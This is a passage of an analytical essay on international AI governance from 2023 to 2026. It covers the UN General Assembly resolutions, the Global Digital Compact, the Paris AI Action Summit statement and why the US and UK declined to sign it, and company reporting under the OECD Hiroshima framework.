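The UN was discussing AI long before 2023, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, explained in a 2026 interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*. UN bodies began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, when a human rights investigator warned that machines might select civilians as targets. The Human Rights Council later took up privacy, surveillance and bias, but the General Assembly did not adopt a resolution of its own on AI in general until 2024.

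On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), without a vote. The United States had drafted it and more than 120 other states backed it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, by the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA). The resolution's full title ends with "for sustainable development", and the UN's press summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, also highlights development. American diplomats had apparently concluded that they could win almost universal support for the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" by attaching them to development, which most members wanted.

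The resolution covers only civilian AI. The draft that the United Nations circulated limits the term "safe, secure and trustworthy" to systems "in the non-military domain", from design to use. This restriction made it easier for military powers to agree, but frontier models do not come in civilian and military versions that an inspector could tell apart. The resolution applies when a hospital uses a model that finds software flaws to protect its patients' records, but not when an army uses the same model to break into another country's power grid.

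The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected to the restriction in *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development* (ARTICLE 19), arguing that blanket military exemptions are inconsistent with international law and that military systems need to be safe at least as much as civilian ones do. It also complained that the resolution promised poorer countries "stronger partnerships" when they urgently needed funding.

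The UN discusses military AI mostly in separate talks from those on civilian AI. According to the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. This separation means negotiators in each set of talks can leave models that have both civilian and military uses to the other.

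China followed with a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. It too covered only non-military AI. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States. The resolution is about training, infrastructure, technology transfer and a stronger voice for developing countries. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which seems to allude to American restrictions on chip sales.

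The United States and China supported each other's resolutions within four months, although they were competing for influence over the same developing countries. China accepted the American language on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States accepted China's language on closing the gap in capabilities. Neither resolution was binding, and neither required the United States to sell more chips or China to open its laboratories to inspectors.

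### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

While the member states negotiated, Secretary-General António Guterres sought independent advice. In October 2023 he appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It published an interim report that December and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

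In its final report, the Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD Principles and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none. Their absence explains much of the resentment that developing countries felt towards the summits.

The report made seven recommendations, among them a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international AI agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The members had consulted people who expected AI to bring almost unlimited benefits and people who feared human extinction, and they concluded they could not tell which future was more likely. They also thought a large new institution would be difficult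 to build. So they preferred to connect existing bodies through a light structure. They added that governments might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

This was a defensible judgement in 2024, and it was probably as far as the UN's members would have gone. But the condition for creating an agency is worrying, because the evidence dilemma that Bengio described applies to institutions as well as to rules. Governments would set up a body with powers to monitor AI only once the risks had clearly grown, yet without such a body they depend largely on developers to tell them whether the risks have grown. Even once that was clear, negotiating a treaty and hiring inspectors would take years.

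On 22 September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation that took up several of the recommendations. It was annexed to a broader text, the *Pact for the Future*. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, but the General Assembly voted not to consider it and then adopted the Pact without a vote. In the Compact, governments agreed to create the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Instead of creating the fund, they asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building. The Pact covers military AI outside the Compact. The Compact does not require anyone to test frontier models and sets no threshold for severe risk.

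### Safety and access

Dwan, who helped negotiate the Compact, remembers strong resistance to discussing safety. She told Goldberg that an older disagreement lay behind it. Western governments and civil society groups had treated AI mainly as a human rights issue, while many developing countries wanted to discuss development and access to a tool that might help them catch up. Their progress had slowed after the financial crisis and again during the COVID-19 pandemic. When negotiators raised AI safety, some of these countries asked, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" They suspected that the result might resemble the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

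Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries may keep nuclear weapons, and all other parties give them up and accept inspections. In exchange, the others were to get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five promised to work towards disarmament. Many countries without weapons think they have kept their side of the bargain and the five have not. A similar arrangement for AI would let the countries that already have frontier developers keep them, and would treat the spread of the technology as the danger.

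The suspicion has some basis in the case of open-weight models. A rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models might prevent some attacks, but Bengio and colleagues find that open-weight models are especially useful to people with few resources. The rule would cost a California company very little if it sells online access to its own models, but a university in Nairobi might lose the only advanced model it can run and adapt itself. The nuclear treaty could at least offer civilian reactors in place of bombs, whereas a general-purpose model uses the same weights to write medical software and attack code. A country could still buy online access to a model with safeguards, but it would depend on a foreign company that could cut off that access.

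In an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026), Bengio used the nuclear comparison to argue for an agreement. He said countries have a rational interest in rules because each wants the others to follow them, and that governments have managed nuclear risks this way. This argument fits two rivals quite well, since each gives up something in return for the other's restraint. It is less persuasive to a government that has no frontier developer to restrain and therefore nothing to trade.

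The main reply to the suspicion is that poorer countries also bear the risks, whoever builds the models. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread beyond rich countries, and it would probably kill more people where hospitals are weak. Low use of AI offers little protection either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption rates probably remain below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that doesn't use it. A hospital with no security staff may be an easier target than a bank in London.

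Several developing countries have acted as though they accept this. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda joined the Seoul statement on severe risks, and Kenya belongs to the network of institutes. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, supported both thresholds for dangerous capabilities and fair access to computing power and data.

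The reply does not remove the grievance, though. A country may agree that it is exposed to the risks and still object that others write the rules, or that it is being asked to accept limits now in return for help that nobody has funded. Some kinds of capacity-building would serve both sides, since a country that can test models itself does not have to take a foreign developer's word for their safety. But a testing institute is a small part of what developing countries mean by capacity-building, which also includes data centres, electricity and schools, and these cost far more. By 2026 Dwan saw governments beginning to agree that they needed to talk about safety and risk management, a change she described as very new.

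## February 2025: the Paris summit and the refusals to sign

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It changed the subject from that of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley and named the event the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came, whereas Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, did not.

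### From safety to action

One reason for the new subject was the need for investment. The Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that the organisers hoped to attract money to Europe's AI sector, in an industry shaped by American and Chinese competition. President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years and promoted France's nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for AI. A host seeking investment has little reason to devote much of the programme to catastrophic risks. CSIS noted that when Macron described a European model of AI, he cited intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. He left out safety and fundamental rights, on which the EU had based its AI policy since 2020.

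France also had a diplomatic reason. Critics had complained that Bletchley and Seoul were not inclusive enough, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. A memo by the French foreign ministry, France Diplomatie, described the country's position on AI as inclusive, sustainable and trusted, and favoured international governance through existing bodies such as the UN and the Global Partnership on AI. A meeting about the dangers of models that only a few companies can build has little to offer most governments, while nearly all of them care about jobs, electricity and access to the technology.

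Work was one of the summit's five themes, according to a handbook by AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations. The aims were to understand how AI would affect jobs and training, and to promote uses that raise both productivity and well-being at work.

Governance had its own working group, which its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, later described in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. Its members looked for points of consensus and tried to map the whole field, from technical standards to safety frameworks. France had therefore kept safety in the preparations, but as one of many subjects that had to fit into a very short statement.

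### The statement's priorities

The French presidency published the final text on 11 February as the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories listed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that it is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration
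- using AI in ways that are good for work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

Three projects were meant to put these priorities into practice. Nine countries (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) founded a platform for "public interest AI" to support shared resources such as data, computing power and skills. An observatory run with the International Energy Agency would study how much energy AI uses. A separate network of observatories would track AI's effects on jobs. The text gives no budget for any of the three.

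The statement covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which means false and misleading content, and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement does not warn of catastrophic harm. It also does not mention frontier models, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

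The statement does not mention testing either, apart from the word "audit" in a long list of projects that the public interest platform might support. It does not include the risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had planned, or set a new date for them. "Note" is also a weak verb in diplomatic language, since a government can note a commitment without endorsing it. None of the companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul presented one at the summit, according to CSIS. They showed new products instead.

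The statement also omits the *International AI Safety Report*, published less than two weeks earlier. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, the British technology department, DSIT, called the report a landmark for international collaboration and noted that it appeared ahead of the Paris summit. Bengio spoke about it at a series of side events. The leaders could have mentioned it briefly without accepting any of its findings. The statement does list upcoming meetings, including a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on ethics, the World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit.

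The signatories did take a side on one question that matters for frontier models, the release of model weights. They promised solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". The statement left the dangers of release, which can't be reversed, entirely to national rules, and few countries had any.

### The last four days of drafting

On 7 February the Council of the European Union (2025) sent member states' delegations a draft with the same title. Comparing it with the final version shows what changed in the last four days, but not what governments had negotiated before then.

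The only substantial change between the draft and the final text concerns governance. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which was the working group's task. In the final text, they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums. The change matters because a map of who governs what would show gaps that a list of discussions could leave out, such as the lack of an international body that checks developers' tests. Neither version shows who asked for the change. It could have been a government that dislikes international governance in general, or one that disputed something on the map.

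The other edits are minor. The drafters filled in the number of countries taking part, named the platform's nine founders in a footnote, and added another footnote linking "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital policy.

The safety paragraph in the summit statement was already weak on 7 February, and its wording did not change after that. Whatever influence the American delegation had, Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February did not weaken the paragraph. If British negotiators asked for stronger language on national security in the final days, they did not get it.

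The Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) also contains a trace of an earlier version of the declaration. It quotes the declaration's aim as "to close all digital divides", while the aim in the published text is only to bridge them.

### Fifty-eight countries and two regional bodies

Press reports disagree about how many signed, partly because the Élysée's first list mixed 57 different states with UN bodies, research institutes, campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face. It had 73 entries, including Estonia twice. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, adding Cambodia and counting the Vatican as a country, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

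The figure of 58 in The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) therefore counts countries alone, and 60 adds the two regional bodies. Computer Weekly gave a figure of 61 countries, while CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs together. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reached 63 by adding the two regional bodies to 61 countries. Neither 61 nor 63 matches the official list. According to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), the Élysée said that more countries might sign, so 61 could include a late signature, though it could also be a mistake.

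All 27 EU member states signed, as did close American allies such as Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Seven African states signed, compared with three at Bletchley. China had stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement nine months earlier but signed this one, which included no commitments for Chinese developers and favoured open models, which China also promotes. Many countries with participants in Paris did not sign, though this may mean little, because some participants were researchers or company staff and could not sign for a government.

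### The American refusal

The US government did not immediately explain its decision not to sign. The best evidence of its reasons is Vance's speech, his first abroad as vice president. But he never mentioned the statement, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), so any reason drawn from the speech is an inference.

Vance made four main points. The United States would keep its lead in AI and wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. AI had to remain free from ideological bias and censorship. AI should make American workers more productive without replacing them. He told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and later added that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

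Vance's most interesting argument was that those asking for regulation are very often the companies that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. The argument has some merit, since small firms can less easily afford lawyers and compliance staff, and he gave the EU's data protection law as an example. It is weaker against a duty to test only the most capable models, because start-ups and graduate students rarely build those. It also does little to explain the refusal to sign, as the Paris statement imposed no duties on companies of any size.

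Vance wanted "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI, and he conceded near the end of his speech that not all safety concerns "go out the window". He was much firmer on security, saying the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and keep adversaries from acquiring threatening capabilities. He also warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, evidently meaning China, one of the signatories.

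The more specific accounts of the American objections are second-hand. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) cited reports that the United States had raised concerns about wording such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". CSIS added that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment. These accounts are plausible because the statement's title mentions sustainability and inclusion, and the statement calls for a global reflection that covers gender equality. Later American statements against global governance of AI are also consistent with the reported dislike of multilateralism, although they cannot prove what officials thought in February 2025.

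The US may also have objected to the promise to keep addressing the risk to information integrity, the only risk for which the signatories made such a promise. Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for making American companies police "so-called misinformation", and an administration that regarded such work as censorship was unlikely to welcome the promise. The statement contained nothing on severe risks for the administration to object to.

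### The British refusal

In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Lord Vallance, a minister, repeated both reasons two weeks later in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

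The United Kingdom signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it was not boycotting the event. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, also mentioned an agreement on the workforce in an answer on Parallel Parliament. The British evidently did not object to France including energy and jobs in the programme.

The text supports the complaint about national security, since it covers only civilian uses of AI and does not mention attacks of any kind. The complaint about governance is harder to accept, because Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which offered no more practical clarity than the Paris statement. Ministers could fairly have argued that general wording was good enough for a first summit but not for a third, fifteen months later. They did not make that argument in public.

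They were also reluctant to name the passages they disliked. Clark told Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) of MLex that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. In April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted removed. Vallance offered to write to her with the details, according to the record on Parallel Parliament. In July, Twycross (2025) repeated the original two reasons almost word for word in a letter to another peer.

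This vagueness encouraged suspicion that Britain had simply followed Washington. Downing Street denied any link, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), and another minister, Alex Norris, repeated the denial the next day. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also doubts the popular explanation, that Britain wanted to stay on good terms with President Trump and avoid tariffs, and suggests looking for causes in domestic politics. The government saw AI as a source of economic growth and was delaying its own AI bill.

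The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and both could be true. A government with moderate objections might sign if its closest ally is signing and decline if it is not. Downing Street's statement that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" would have suited audiences in both London and Washington. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the summit, which would also have suited both audiences.

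### An amendment for both

If the reported reasons are right, the United States and the United Kingdom wanted nearly opposite changes to the text. The United States would have preferred less on multilateral cooperation, inclusion and the environment, while the United Kingdom wanted more detail on global governance and more on threats to national security.

If France had cut the passages on inclusion and sustainability, it might have pleased the Americans, but the British complaints would have remained, and many developing countries would have lost their main reason to sign. If it had instead added a promise that governments would share the results of tests for cyberattack capabilities, the text would have addressed national security and made governance more practical, as the British wanted. But the Americans would surely have asked who would receive the results, because China was taking part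 in the summit.

The United States and Britain might have been more likely to sign a narrower text. Vance promised to prevent the theft and misuse of AI, and British ministers cared about security, so both governments could perhaps have accepted a short paragraph about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The paragraph would have had to avoid calling for global institutions or for sharing sensitive knowledge with rivals. Even then, the Americans might have refused to sign because of the rest of the document.

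### Three kinds of critics

People who worried about severe risks found the statement too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign because it was vague and unambitious, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", as CSIS reported. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the text failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and contained no tools for holding companies accountable. Her institute had made a similar criticism on 10 February, before anyone had refused to sign, in UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

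Some of these critics welcomed Britain's refusal to sign. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, listed it among the hopeful signs because Britain had objected to the lack of substance on governance and security. This reading assumes that Britain's official reasons were its real ones.

Others thought the refusal did harm. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain risked undercutting its credibility as a leader on trustworthy AI. The charity's main concern was misinformation, the one risk the signatories had promised to address, so it had more to lose from the refusal than the groups concerned about biological weapons. In the Lords debate in April, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the government was "going backwards" after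 Bletchley and Seoul. Practical damage is hard to show, though, because British officials went on working with their French counterparts, and the United Kingdom now coordinates the international network of AI institutes.

A third group agreed with Vance that regulation was the problem. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised his rejection of precautionary rules. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the claim that regulation stifles innovation. She asked in Computer Weekly who would benefit from untested AI, for example in healthcare. Little of this dispute was about the summit statement itself, which imposed no rules.

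France could answer the safety critics by pointing out that far more countries signed the Paris statement than had signed at Bletchley or Seoul. The text commended both earlier summits, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented it as building on them in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The summit also produced new organisations, among them a foundation for public interest AI called Current AI and a coalition for sustainable AI, which France leads with two UN agencies, according to UNEP. Mike Bracken, a British consultant on digital government, told Computer Weekly that these mattered far more than the communiqué because, in his experience, change comes from institutions and money rather than the "warm words" of statements.

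This is a good defence of the summit as a whole, and diplomats can overrate texts, but it does not explain why the safety paragraph was so thin. Governments could have founded Current AI and still included a sentence on biological weapons, or at least set a new date for the thresholds. Inviting more countries made agreement harder, as CSIS observed, yet at Bletchley 28 countries, including China and India, had accepted much stronger language about the dangers.

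### Whether Paris caused the split

Much of the disagreement in Paris predated the summit, although the headlines suggested that a consensus on AI safety had collapsed in two days. China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement and the suspicions of developing countries at the UN had already shown it. The largest change came when Trump became US president in January 2025. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that Trump had criticised the Biden administration's wariness about AI, and that Vance did the same in Paris. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the speech as underscoring a widening rift, which implies that the rift already existed.

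France's own choices also mattered, and they cannot all have been a reaction to Trump. A working group that had met for seven months by February must have started in the summer of 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and by then France had decided to treat safety as one topic among several. France's hopes for investment also moved it closer to Vance than the speeches suggested. CSIS observed that Vance agreed with Macron's shift of emphasis from risks to opportunities. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke right after Vance, who did not stay to listen, and she too talked mostly about investment and growth.

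The Paris summit seems to have revealed the American break rather than caused it, but it seems to have helped cause the loss of the work on severe risks. If the text had been like the Bletchley Declaration, the United Kingdom would probably have signed it, and the thresholds would have stayed on the agenda even if the United States had refused. This is a guess, because the negotiations were private, and France might have lost some of the other signatures with a stronger text.

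The refusals also damaged confidence in the summits. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end, and preferred to focus on the UN's new panel and the Global Partnership on AI.

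## 2025 and 2026: company reporting to the OECD

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire in which companies describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The OECD publishes the answers under the companies' names. The framework is the OECD's most concrete work on the subject because it collects companies' accounts of what they actually do, rather than stating what developers ought to do, as the AI Principles do.

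### The code behind the questionnaire

The framework began with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, Japan and France. At its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) on generative AI. Its digital ministers adopted the two main texts that December, a month after Bletchley. These are a set of guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and a code of conduct that encourages developers to take 11 actions. The actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for two Washington research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, traces this history.

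The code is voluntary, and without monitoring it would have been hard to distinguish from another declaration. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 promised to develop, with the OECD's support, ways to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and collected comments from companies, academics and civil society groups.

### What a company files

An organisation that develops or uses advanced AI can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. India qualifies through the Partnership, and the Indian company Infosys has reported. China, one of the two countries where most frontier developers are based, meets none of the three conditions, so companies based there cannot report.

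The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections. Several bear directly on frontier AI, covering how a company tests a model before it leaves development, whether outside experts help to assess the risks, and how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft. Others cover copyright, digital literacy and the UN's development goals. No question mentions biological or chemical weapons or loss of control, so a developer could complete the form without discussing any of them. The form takes about three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*.

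The OECD publishes every submission in full without assessing its substance. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff confirm only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. The company attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The company then appears on an OECD webpage under the "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says neither endorses the company's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code.

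The OECD's only sanction is to delist a company, which it may do if the company fails to report for more than a year, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that is "not in line with its submission". For example, it could delist a developer that reports never releasing a model without outside testing and then releases one without it. But the OECD has no inspectors, so it would have to learn of the breach from someone else, perhaps a journalist or a former employee.

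### The first 25 reports

The OECD published 19 company reports in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. Its September paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, compared the answers in the first 20 reports under the questionnaire's seven headings, but did not test whether those answers were true.

The OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated" ways to evaluate and reduce risks. These included adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and AI tools that help staff understand how a model behaves. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reported that larger developers tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information with clients through contracts. The OECD also found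 that companies increasingly recognised the importance of sharing information about risk management.

These findings are modest, and the word "increasingly" needs some caution because this was the first round of reporting. The OECD had no earlier reports to compare with, so any trend must be based largely on the companies' own accounts of their progress.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, received 110 responses to a survey and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. The group included frontier developers, telephone companies, consultants and a preparatory school in South Korea.

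Thirteen of the organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, so readers could not judge whether the tests worked. Bogen and colleagues note that many questions asked only whether a company did something, which let a company answer that it had a policy without explaining it.

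The length of a company's report does not correspond to how dangerous its models are. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28, the school's at 14 and Anthropic's at 10. They observe that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than others, despite having the staff to give more, because they prefer to direct readers to documents they manage themselves.

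### One answer on severe risk

The opening question of the first version is how a company defines and classifies different types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Principle 1.4 of the OECD's Recommendation depends on the word "unreasonable" but does not define it.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks. Under the framework, OpenAI scores its models' capabilities. If a model scores "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before deploying it, and if a model scores "Critical", before developing it any further. OpenAI also uses "defined risk thresholds" to sort risks into acceptable, requiring mitigation, and unacceptable. The risks it watches include help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

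This is more than any government promised at Bletchley or Paris. OpenAI publicly accepts two points at which it should stop unless it has adequate safeguards, and readers can cite that commitment if the company later releases a dangerous model.

In its answer, OpenAI mentions thresholds without stating any. It does not explain what test result would make a model "High" for biology, or who decides that the safeguards are sufficient. The OECD asked what "unreasonable" means, and OpenAI replied with a procedure that depends on the word "sufficiently". The Preparedness Framework may have more detail, but readers would then be relying on a document that OpenAI can rewrite.

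OpenAI's answer on testing is easier to check. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside specialists from 29 countries tried to make the model cause harm, and some had access for several months. OpenAI also names METR and Apollo, two independent testing groups, and links to a document with their findings on its o1 model. These are the most credible claims in the report because outsiders can confirm or deny them. For example, a reader can open the document or ask METR whether it did the work.

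OpenAI publishes the findings of outside testers only "where possible and relevant", and it decides what is relevant. According to the report, the specialists spoke 45 languages between them. That range is useful for finding offensive or biased output, but it doesn't show how hard anyone tried to get a model to help with a pathogen.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question about unreasonable risks in one sentence, which refers the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. It refers the reader to the Hub for nearly every other question too. A company can change its website at any time, so someone who wants to compare Anthropic's practices in 2025 and 2027 may find only the later version. Anthropic could fairly say in its defense that the information was already public and that copying it out would help nobody.

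The first version of the OECD's questions is mostly about procedures, and a company can describe a procedure accurately without revealing whether it has ever delayed a release. It would be harder to answer vaguely if the OECD asked each developer which of the models it released in the past year had reached the developer's highest risk level, who outside the company tested them and for how long, and what the company changed as a result.

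### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026 in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, and presented it again on 2 June at a side event of its own Ministerial Council Meeting. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work), so that each can focus on the questions that apply to it. It is simpler, which should help small firms, and it covers AI agents. It also links to an OECD catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, where companies can point to the evaluation methods they use. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out.

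Bogen and colleagues had recommended both the mix of question types and clearer guidance for different kinds of organisation. But the revision did not make the reports easier to verify. The OECD still states on its public list that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions.

More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them were on the public list by late November. Others, including Anthropic, reported without having pledged. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, including nine from France (which had none in 2025), seven from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. The newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. The framework thus grew mostly by adding companies that use AI. Cohere, a Canadian company, was the main addition among developers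 of large general-purpose models.

The change of version also led to a long gap in publication. The OECD's rules require a report at least every 12 months, but its list shows no new publications between 29 December 2025 and 2 October 2026. OpenAI's second report appeared more than 17 months after its first. The OECD was partly responsible for the delay because it was rewriting the form, so companies had some reason to wait. Still, the OpenAI report on the list in September 2026 covered the safety testing of GPT-4o and o1, which were old models by then.

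### What companies reported about agents

Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a December 2026 blog post. Twenty of the 26 (77%) described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explained how they include agents when they manage risks over a system's life. Only eight (31%) described assessing the whole system, which includes the model, the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it does.

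The last figure matters most for severe risks. A model that can explain a software flaw does limited damage in a chat window, but it may be able to exploit the flaw if its operator lets it run code, gives it a stored password and connects it to the company's network. Someone who tests only the model will miss this difference, a problem Singapore's institute had also raised in the network of safety institutes. Company size does not seem to be the main obstacle, because one of the eight has fewer than ten employees and asks of each tool "what it could do without human action".

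The other 18 may assess whole systems without having written about it, so they are not necessarily ignoring these risks. The 77% is not a measure of frontier safety, because a school and a frontier developer count equally towards it. If all six organisations without agent-specific practices were small users of other companies' products, there would be little cause for alarm, but a single frontier developer among them would be serious. The totals do not show what kind of organisations these six are, but a reader could find out by going through the reports.

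Both OECD posts give their authors' views, not the organisation's official position. The OECD plans a fuller analysis using reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

### Developers that have not reported

As of late November 2026, Meta and xAI did not appear on the list for either year. Neither did Mistral AI, the leading French developer, although it had pledged in May to report. Amazon reported in October 2025 and pledged to do so again, but its second report had not appeared a year later. Google reported in 2025 and apparently again in 2026. South Korea's entries come from the preparatory school and a company called By My Side Labs, while Samsung Electronics and Naver are missing.

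Some companies absent from the list, such as Meta and Naver, have still published their own safety frameworks. It is unclear why these companies did not take part. But Meta has released the weights of many of its models, and the questions about how a developer tests a model before release are especially important for such models because nobody can recall them.

Seventeen organisations joined the task force that helped to design the framework, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them submitted a report.

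### Incidents

The questionnaire covers incidents only lightly. It asks whether companies use incident reports to identify risks and whether they share information about incidents with others, but it doesn't ask them to list any incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered yes to the first question.

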